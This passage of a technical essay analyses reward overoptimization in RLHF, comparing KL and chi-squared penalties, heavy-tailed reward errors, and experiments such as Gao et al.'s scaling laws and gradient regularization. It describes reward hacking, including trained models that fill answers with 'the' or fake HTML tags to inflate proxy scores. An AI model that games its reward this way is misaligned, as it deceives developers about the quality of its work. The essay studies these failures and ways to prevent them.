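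The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, compares the two theorems for a standard normal V. The average of V after selection is ∫v·φ(v)·P(X > t − v)dv divided by ∫φ(v)·P(X > t − v)dv, where φ is the standard normal density. The Pareto error is the one used above, and the normal error has the same mean (1.5) and standard deviation (0.87).

| Threshold on U | Share that passes, Pareto error | Average V, Pareto error | Average V, normal error |
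|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.11 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 56 |

Light selection works about equally well with either type of error. Beyond a threshold of about 3, true reward in the Pareto column falls back toward zero, which is overoptimization.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. V had a standard deviation of 2 and X, in most cases, had one of 1, so most of the variation came from true reward. V rose steadily with n when the errors were normal, but when they were lognormal or Student t, it started to decline at an n between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six combinations. When the errors came from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably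 above zero.

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about best-of-n. They show that the gain in proxy reward is at most of order (log n)^(1/θ), where θ measures how fast the tails fall, and conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But the bound limits only the proxy's gain, and V can still lose its earlier gains while the proxy rises slowly. The bound also doesn't cover lognormal or Student t errors, because their tails are too heavy.

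### When the errors depend on quality

The threshold results rely heavily on the independence assumption, which is hard to believe. A review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* on the Alignment Forum gives the example of smiles, which ordinarily indicate happy people but wouldn't in a world full of inanimate copies of smiling faces. A proxy usually fails because optimization leads to situations where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, which is different from adding random noise.

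If the error is independent of true quality V, selecting for high scores never does worse than chance, because a response with a higher V is at least as likely to pass, whatever the error's distribution. When the error depends on V, selection can give terrible results even if the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example where bad responses get large errors, half of them upward and half downward. The errors cancel on average, but the worst responses get the most extreme scores, including the highest.

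The encouraging conclusion of Theorem 6 can also fail when the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal V, with a normal error of standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. This evaluator is unbiased and more accurate than one that makes such errors everywhere. Yet very high scores now come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, so the average V no longer grows without limit. The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, because within that range a larger V makes a very high score much more likely, but the average is still bounded.

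*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a heavy-tailed example in which true reward falls to its minimum. True reward V is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is zero, and low values of V come with large errors. In one version, the chance that the error X exceeds x for a given V is exp(−V·(x³ − 1)). Averaged over V, this is the same Pareto distribution as before, with a tail of 1/x³. But among responses with an error above x, V averages only 1/x³. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 100 therefore reduces the average true reward from 1 to about one millionth. In this family of examples, a lighter-tailed error makes true reward fall faster, so the tail alone doesn't determine how much true reward is lost.

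The low-KL policies of Theorem 3 would do little harm even here. At t = 1,000, 1% of responses would have a true reward near zero, which would lower the average from 1 to about 0.99. Strong Goodhart requires a policy that often produces the high-error responses.

### Would training find such a policy?

Theorems 1 and 3 show that policies with these properties exist, but not whether training would produce one. In the Pareto example, the reference model scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A training run that draws ten million responses from a policy close to the reference model has about a 1% chance of sampling a score above 1,000, and practically no chance of sampling one above a million. It would find scores above 20, which occur once in 8,000 responses, and reinforce those first.

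A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* made a related objection. To learn such a policy, the model would have to produce some of the extreme responses during training, where developers could see them. Rewards large enough to change the policy despite being rare should stand out as outliers. The commenter allowed that a model which has learned to maximize its reward signal might work out the reward function and produce an extreme response it had never tried, but considered this much more speculative.

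The reply called this a fair criticism. The post had claimed that it might be impossible to tell from the policy's outputs alone whether the policy was exploiting errors, and the post's author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect, for instance if an agent learned from situations it simulated internally.

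The objection is strong for current methods, as long as someone looks at the rewards. The policy with t = 1,000,000 gives an extreme response once in 100,000 responses, so a person reading a thousand outputs would probably see nothing unusual. Sorting the outputs by score would reveal the extreme responses immediately. The post cautions against comparing this behavior to a model that waits for a chance to seize power, because the extreme responses require no awareness or hidden goal, and their frequency does not depend on what would make a takeover succeed.

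Kwa and colleagues also concede that the low-KL policies are only one family among many that score well on the penalized objective. Training could drive the KL divergence to zero, but they think proxy reward and KL divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which might let true reward grow as well.

A capped version of the example shows how this could happen. Let X be Pareto but capped at 1,000,000, and let V be standard normal and independent of X. An optimum now exists for every β, and it raises the average V by 1/β, just as it would without any error. At β = 1, the factor exp(1,000,000) outweighs the maximum error's reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so practically every response has that error, but the average V still rises by 1. The KL divergence is log(10¹⁸) + ½, or about 42 nats.

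With a KL budget of 8 nats, by contrast, the optimal policy can produce the maximum error about a fifth of the time, since 0.2·log(0.2 × 10¹⁸) + 0.8·log(0.8) is about 7.8. For the usual formula to give that share, 10⁻¹⁸·exp(1,000,000/β) must be about ¼, so β is about 25,000 and V rises by 0.00004. Using the 8 nats to raise V alone would have raised it by 4.

The paper uses a toy model to reach a similar conclusion about KL caps and about Ziegler and colleagues' method of adjusting β to hit a KL target. In the model, the policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, the frequency of reward hacking (giving responses with extremely high X) and the severity of the hacks. To raise the proxy reward without increasing KL, it has to make the hacks more severe while either making them rarer or letting quality drop. Kwa and colleagues argue that once the proxy reward is large, letting quality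 drop works much better, so true reward probably ends up near its starting value.

This argument works only if the severity of hacks is capped. If the Pareto error has no cap, rarer and more severe hacks can raise the proxy reward without limit using any part of the budget, however small, so sacrificing quality is unnecessary. With the cap, lowering V from 1 to 0 frees half a nat of the budget, and using it for more frequent hacks adds about 12,000 points of proxy reward.

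The gain at β = 1 depends on error and true reward being independent, as the threshold results do. Every response there comes from the tiny set with the maximum error, so true reward depends entirely on how good those responses are. If they are gibberish, V falls, by up to nine standard deviations at a KL divergence of 42 nats. In a reply under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one author expected error and true reward to be dependent in practice, and thought the outcome would depend mostly on the quality of the responses with extreme errors.

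Kwa and colleagues also trained a language model on a proxy reward with a deliberately heavy-tailed error. They used Pythia 1B, a small open model, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed term based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near a target of 0.5 and did not clip the rewards. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later it wrote responses full of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

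So training can find extreme errors despite a KL target, at least when it can reach them in small steps. Adding one more "the" is an easy step from almost any text, but no such steps lead to an isolated junk string with a huge score. The failure was also obvious from the later outputs, whereas the policies in Theorem 3 are nearly undetectable. The paper illustrates the failure with sample responses but doesn't measure how true reward changed, and it notes that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

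## Do real reward models fail in this way?

Measurements so far suggest that reward models don't have tails heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart. Optimizing a reward model too hard still makes true reward fall, most likely because the model's errors depend on how good the response is.

### Measuring the tails

Measuring the error X would require knowing the true reward V, so Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward U instead. They argue that if U is light-tailed, X very probably is too, because otherwise the heavy tails of X and V would have to cancel out.

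The experiments used two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which the chat model Llama 2 7B had written after five random starting tokens.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores with two standard tools, Q–Q plots and the Hill estimator. A Q–Q plot sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at its rank in a sample from a known distribution, such as the normal. The points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape, and curve upward at the right end if the scores have a heavier tail. The Hill estimator averages log(score/k-th highest score) over the k highest scores. With a tail of 1/x^a, the result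 stays near 1/a over a range of k, or about ⅓ for the Pareto distribution used earlier. With a light tail, it keeps drifting as k changes.

Pythia's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the texts written by Llama also looked roughly normal. They fell below the line for an exponential distribution and gave no stable Hill estimate. Starling's scores for random tokens were more ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, one outlier on the exponential plot, and a Hill estimate near 0.20 over part of its range.

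The estimate of 0.20 is consistent with an exponential tail as well as the 1/x⁵ tail it nominally implies. An exponential sample of the same size gives about 0.17 from its 200 highest scores and 0.21 from its 550 highest. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the texts written by Llama, because a chat model is a more realistic reference model than a generator of random tokens.

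Sampling can't reveal much about very rare responses. If the reference model gives a certain kind of response once in a million times, a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including one. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding strings that get past a chat model's safety training, to search for high-scoring sequences. They ran it against Starling for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens.

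The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. (The paper prints this average without the minus sign, but its final result is correct only with it.) The probability that Llama would write this sequence is e^(−1339.7). A policy that gave it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × (1339.7 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

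and would gain only 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026 points of reward. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could give only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary texts. If scores are normal, that would raise the average by almost five standard deviations. So a policy has no reason to use junk of this kind.

These results are reassuring, but they cover only two open models from 2023–24. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a method that improves a sequence step by step can easily miss an isolated flaw. Since a model has finitely many possible inputs, the tests can only show whether its scores look heavy-tailed over the range tested.

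Measuring U without X is enough to rule out one failure, because proxy reward can grow without limit at almost no KL divergence only if U is heavy-tailed. But measurements of U don't reveal the lower tail of V, which determines how much true reward a policy can lose within a KL budget. A reward model might score disastrous responses only a few points below mediocre ones. Then V would have a heavy lower tail and X a heavy upper one, even though U showed no heavy tail.

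### Clipping the reward

If a reward does have a heavy upper tail, developers can remove it by clipping, which counts every score above a cap as equal to the cap. In the earlier Pareto example, a policy that scored above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a cap of 20, which the reference model exceeds once in 8,000 responses, the same policy gains less than 0.2 points. Applying a smooth function that levels off to the reward has a similar effect. Researchers who train agents on Atari games clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, which Kwa and colleagues mention as a case where changing the reward does no harm.

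Clipping is harmful when the extreme values are real, as with the trading profits mentioned earlier. Suppose one trading strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on most days but loses 10,000 on one day in a thousand. The second loses about 8 a day on average. If the reward is clipped to between −10 and 10, the second strategy's average reward is 1.99 a day, so training would favor it over the first. On the worst days, the clipped reward is 9,990 too high, so U is bounded but the error now has the heavy tail.

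For a chatbot with a learned reward model, clipping the reward seems to do little harm, because a score 20 standard deviations above the average is much more likely to be a mistake than a sign of an extraordinarily good answer.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Researchers had seen true reward fall during optimization before anyone measured these tails. The best-known experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward.

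Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

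The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two simple curves fit its change from the starting value:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The first term describes the early gains, while the second grows more slowly at first but eventually outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak.

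Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, the constant a was almost the same for every size of proxy, while b shrank as the proxy grew. So a larger proxy didn't improve the early gains much, but it delayed and softened the decline.

The fits also show why KL is a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, and more to reach the same decline. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL.

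Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but in one experiment they varied its strength, with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized run, but no higher gold scores. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier without changing the trade-off between gold score and KL, so stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment would have worked as well. They caution that this result could depend on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty.

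Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model either. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the best-of-n form, fit about as well, so the data don't clearly favor one of these two formulas.

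### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal values with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

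σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K is the sub-Gaussian bound from before. The other limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can't identify good responses outside those comparisons. At most, it can return the best relevant one from the comparisons, and the largest of N normal values is on average at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean.

With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is about 13.3 nats, so a larger KL budget can't raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats.

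Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n or an idealized KL-penalized policy could reach. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for a straight line in M. They reweighted samples from the reference model instead of training a policy, so the formula remains untested in reinforcement learning.

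The fit is also indirect evidence about the tails of the gold scores. If their upper tail were exponential, the peak should grow like log M instead of √(log M), because the largest of many exponential values grows faster than the largest of many normal values. The two forms fit the smallest proxy almost equally well (R² of 0.990 and 0.992), but statistical tests favor √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. This suggests that the scores of a fairly recent large reward model behave more like normal values than exponential ones, at least over the range covered by 8,192 responses per prompt.

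The theory, however, predicts a plateau rather than a decline. In the proof of the achievable gain, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so overoptimization can't occur on average at any KL divergence. A response that appears in no comparison gets the average score, whereas real reward models can give very high scores to responses unlike any in their training data.

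### Errors that depend on quality

If errors were normal and independent of quality, true reward would rise whenever the proxy did. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that something else must explain their falling gold scores. They suspect that the reward model learns patterns that hold in its training data and fail elsewhere. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length makes them worse, while their scores keep rising.

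In this example, the error may be nearly unrelated to quality among ordinary answers, but among very long ones it grows as quality falls. In the earlier case with normal distributions, the policy with the highest proxy reward lowered true reward once the correlation between error and quality was below −½. The correlation could be well above −½ on a reward model's training data and still fall below it during optimization.

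Kwa and colleagues also attribute overoptimization to dependence between error and true reward, because they found light tails in open reward models and proved that light-tailed errors don't cause overoptimization when they are independent of true reward. They mention that a better search might still find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones don't. These explanations seem less natural than dependence, but the measurements don't rule them out.

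The unbiased evaluator described earlier makes errors only when the true reward V is between −1 and 1. It shows how errors that depend on V can cause a decline even with light tails. The table, calculated for this example, gives the average V among responses that score above a threshold. The last column is for an evaluator that makes the same errors at every value of V.

| Threshold on U | Average V, errors only for middling responses | Average V, errors everywhere |
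|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |

The more accurate evaluator works better at first, then much worse as selection gets stricter. A response with V = 2 always scores 2, but a mediocre response can score 4 if its error is large enough, so strict selection favors mediocre responses. At very high thresholds, the average V slowly rises again toward its limit of 1.

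The ideal KL-penalized policy does somewhat better than a strict threshold here, but it also stops improving. As β falls from 1.4 to 0.5, its average true reward stays between 0.43 and 0.49, whereas with independent errors it would rise from 0.7 to 2. The evaluator in this example is right on average at every level of quality, and we can't expect that of a real reward model.

### A bounded reward can still fail

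Bounded rewards keep the proxy reward from growing without limit, but a policy can still exploit a flaw. Suppose every ordinary response scores 0, while one worthless kind of response gets the maximum score of 1. If the reference model gives the worthless kind once in a million times, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A budget of 10 nats, one of Ziegler and colleagues' targets, would still let the policy give the worthless kind about 76% of the time.

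Under a KL penalty, the odds of the worthless kind of response are 10⁻⁶·exp(1/β). This kind makes up 2.2% of responses at β = 0.1, half at β = 0.072, and 99.8% at β = 0.05. A developer who lowered β slightly to get more improvement could turn a model with a nearly harmless flaw into a useless one. Sampling from the reference model beforehand would probably not have revealed the flaw.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this kind of failure with a bounded reward. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another small language model, which could see the correct solution, graded the answers from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the trained model began adding excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised its grades. The 1.5-billion-parameter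 model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

### The KL penalty against other remedies

In the same experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 55.5% accuracy with the KL penalty, one of the best results for that penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues did better with gradient regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the objective's gradient instead of the distance from the reference model.

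Gradient regularization is based on the idea that a reward model's mistakes are often sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response causes a large change in the score. If true reward changes more gradually, such a peak must contain an error. A large gradient is a sign that training is near a sharp peak, so penalizing it should steer the policy toward flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues apply the penalty by computing the gradient before and after moving the model's parameters slightly along it, then using the difference. Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

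The next table gives their results, which are accuracies on GSM8K and win rates against reference responses on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The language model GPT-4.1 Nano judged the AlpacaFarm comparisons.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
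| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, language model as grader | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, language model as grader | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

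The KL penalty beat training without a penalty every time the grader was a reward model or a language model, although the difference for the smaller GSM8K model is within the variation between runs. The AlpacaFarm results are evidence against the view that a KL penalty only replaces early stopping, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early, based on the win rate in training, and the penalty still helped. However, the models were small, and the best method in every row did not use a KL penalty.

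Ackermann and colleagues also tested resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. But resetting the reference worked better than any fixed β they tried with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, resets raised the Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. The outcome of training therefore depends on more than the optimal policy. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to smaller gradients late in each round.

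Another approach is to correct the reward model itself. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this by fine-tuning an ordinary reward model. In each round, they use the current reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 sampled responses, then train it to score those winners lower relative to responses from a reference model, while still predicting the human comparisons. This should reduce undeserved high scores while preserving those that the comparisons support.

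Xu and colleagues tested this by having a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarize Reddit posts. Another language model judged how often its summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL, in nats | Win rate without | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy was nearly useless without a KL penalty and useful with one. With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty made the policy worse, and the best policy was 114 nats from the reference model, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. The pessimistic model beat the ordinary one with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Its advantage was clearer at continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where it scored 98.3 against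 91.8.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, criticize the KL penalty for measuring distance from the reference model rather than from the reward model's training data. A response can be unlikely under the reference model but similar to that data, in which case its score may be quite reliable. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that the training data would not have at that point. They compared responses generated during RLHF with responses from the initial model, and checked how often the reward model and a gold reward model scored the same response higher. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the two models agreed 75.9% of the time for supported responses but only 58.1% for unsupported ones.

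Dai and colleagues' method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the other values unchanged. They report that it prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tested. The difference in accuracy is good evidence that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar text, which was the original reason for staying close to the reference model. But it also suggests that the policy should stay close to the reward model's training data rather than to the reference model.

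A method that is too pessimistic about the reward can do worse than ordinary PPO training. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) consider a range of plausible rewards around the learned one. A standard robust method chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. They instead measure how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each plausible reward, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Their method has no explicit KL penalty in its objective and reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO. The standard robust method reached only 0.79.

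Developers have begun to drop the KL penalty when they train models to reason. For mathematics, they can often use a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves less room for error than a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams left the penalty out of such training, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Ackermann and colleagues' own results with rule-based checks support leaving it out, since the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one.

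Rule-based rewards can still lead training in the wrong direction. In the GSM8K runs, the model also earned reward for correct formatting, and without regularization it focused too much on this easier part of the task. Something similar happened on MATH, which has harder problems and no separate format reward. In the categories where a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved under 20% of the problems, accuracy without regularization rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest categories, it kept rising slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy in the hardest categories reached 16.2%. But the decline without regularization was less than one percentage point, far smaller than the collapse Ackermann and colleagues saw with a language model as grader.

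## What does a chi-squared penalty bound that a KL penalty does not?

A limit on the chi-squared divergence from the reference model limits how far the average of any quantity can move, as long as the quantity has finite variance under the reference model. A KL limit does this only for light-tailed quantities. A chi-squared limit therefore prevents the inflation of proxy reward in the Pareto example, which requires very little KL divergence, but it also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance.

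### Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm

The chi-squared divergence is the average of w² under the reference model, minus 1:

χ²(π‖π0) = E0[w²] − 1 = E_π[w] − 1.

The two forms agree because π(y) = w(y)·π0(y). Since w averages 1 under the reference model, χ² is also the variance of w under that model. KL averages log w over the trained model's responses, while χ² averages w itself. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the χ² average.

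The average E_π[w] is the coverage coefficient C, so C = 1 + χ². C measures how well data from the reference model cover the trained model's responses, which matters most when a method learns from a fixed set of preference data. If the trained model always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 1,000 samples, C is 1,000, and it takes about 1,000 reference samples to see that response once. The χPO paper uses half of χ² as its divergence, so a coefficient of β there corresponds to β/2 here.

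The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

KL = E_π[log w] ≤ log E_π[w] = log(1 + χ²).

A policy with a χ² of 20 therefore has a KL divergence of at most 3.04 nats. KL divergence does not bound χ², because a policy can have almost no KL divergence and a very large χ².

### A bound that needs only a variance

For any quantity f,

E_π[f] − E0[f] = E0[(w − 1)·(f − E0[f])].

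By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is √χ², so

|E_π[f] − E0[f]| ≤ √( χ² · Var0(f) ).

This bound limits the inflation of the proxy reward when f = X and the loss of true reward when f = V. It needs only a finite variance, while the KL bound needed a finite exponential average.

The earlier policy raised the probability of a disaster worth −1,000,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand responses. Its KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, but its χ² is (10⁻³)²/10⁻⁹, or about 1,000. The reference model's standard deviation is 10⁶·√(10⁻⁹), or about 32, so a policy with a χ² of 1 can lower the average by at most 32.

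For light-tailed quantities, the KL bound is often much tighter than the χ² bound. Shifting a normal distribution by four standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 8 nats, which is exactly the minimum the KL bound requires for that shift. The same shift gives a χ² divergence of e¹⁶ − 1, or about 8.9 million, at which Cauchy–Schwarz allows a shift of almost 3,000 standard deviations. But a χ² limit also limits KL, so both bounds can be used. With a χ² of 300, Cauchy–Schwarz allows a shift of 17.3 standard deviations, while the KL bound allows only 3.4 for a sub-Gaussian quantity.

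A chi-squared penalty also helps when rewards are bounded. Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response one time in a million. With a KL limit of 10 nats, the trained policy can give that response 76% of the time. If log(1 + χ²) is limited to 10 instead, the share can't exceed about √(e¹⁰·10⁻⁶), or 15%. At 13.8 nats, however, the policy could give that response every time under either limit.

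### The Pareto example again

The Pareto scores used earlier, which exceed x with probability 1/x³, have a variance of 0.75. The low-KL policies raised the probability of a score above t from 1/t³ to 10/t, which gives a χ² of about (10/t)²·t³ = 100t.

| t | Gain in average score | KL, in nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

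As t grows, the KL divergence of these policies falls and their χ² divergence rises. Any policy that gains 15 points has a χ² divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

This protection disappears if the tail is heavier. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5, which gives a mean of 3 and an infinite variance. If we again raise the probability of a score above t to 10/t, the new mean is about 33, because scores above t average 3t. But χ² is only about (10/t)²·t^1.5 = 100/√t, which is 0.01 at t = 10⁸ and 0.0001 at t = 10¹². If true reward has a finite variance, its mean can move by at most 0.1 standard deviations at the first value of t and 0.01 at the second. The failure that Kwa and colleagues proved for KL therefore also occurs with χ², but it requires a heavier tail.

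A real reward model's errors have a maximum, so their variance is finite, but a developer may badly underestimate it because a sample could easily miss a rare, large error. If the reward model overrates one response in a million by 1,000 standard deviations of the ordinary scores, that response alone adds 10⁻⁶ × 1,000² = 1 times the ordinary variance, which doubles the total.

### Reweighting in proportion to the score

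Consider the objective E_π[U] − β·χ². In terms of the density ratio, it is E0[wU − βw²] + β, where w must average 1 and can't be negative. With a multiplier τ for the constraint on the average, each response's w should maximize wU − βw² − τw. The solution is

w(y) = max( 0, (U(y) − τ)/(2β) ),

where τ takes the value that makes w average 1. If no ratio reaches zero, this simplifies to w = 1 + (U − E0[U])/(2β). An extra point of proxy reward adds 1/(2β) to a response's ratio, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies the ratio by e^(1/β).

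The next table applies this formula to the invented example with three responses: an adequate summary A, a good summary B, and a junk response C that the proxy overrates. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 5, and their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

| | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 48.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 29.9% | 50.7% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 69.8% |
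| C | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 30.2% |
| Average proxy reward | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.91 |
| Average true reward | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.40 |
| χ² | 0 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 92 |

At β = 0.15, for example, τ is 1.01, so the ratio is 0.99/0.3 = 3.3 for B and 3.99/0.3 = 13.3 for C. True reward reaches 1.97 out of 2, while no KL penalty gets it above about 1.49 in this example. Halving the KL coefficient from 1 to 0.5 raised C's share from 3.5% to 51%, but cutting the chi-squared coefficient tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, raises it only to 30%.

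The χ² penalty also limits C's share when the error is much larger. If C scored 100 instead of 5, its share at β = 0.15 would be 33%. With the KL penalty at β = 0.5, C's share reached 99.8% at a score of only 8.

With a chi-squared penalty, a best policy exists whenever the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference model. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy's gain in the penalized objective is at most √(χ²·Var0(U)) − β·χ², which never exceeds Var0(U)/(4β). The Pareto scores had no best policy under any KL penalty, but they have one here. When β is at most ¼, it multiplies each response's reference probability by max(0, U − τ)/(2β). For the probabilities to sum to 1, the reference model's average of max(0, U − τ), which is 1/(2τ²), must equal 2β, so τ = 1/(2√β). The average score is then 3τ, and 1 + χ² is 4τ³. The average score is 4.7 at β = 0.1 and 15 at β = 0.01. A gain of 15 points over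 the reference model requires τ = 5.5 and a χ² of about 665. The Cauchy–Schwarz minimum is only 300 because it allows negative probabilities.

If β is large enough that no ratio reaches zero, the gain in true reward is also easy to calculate:

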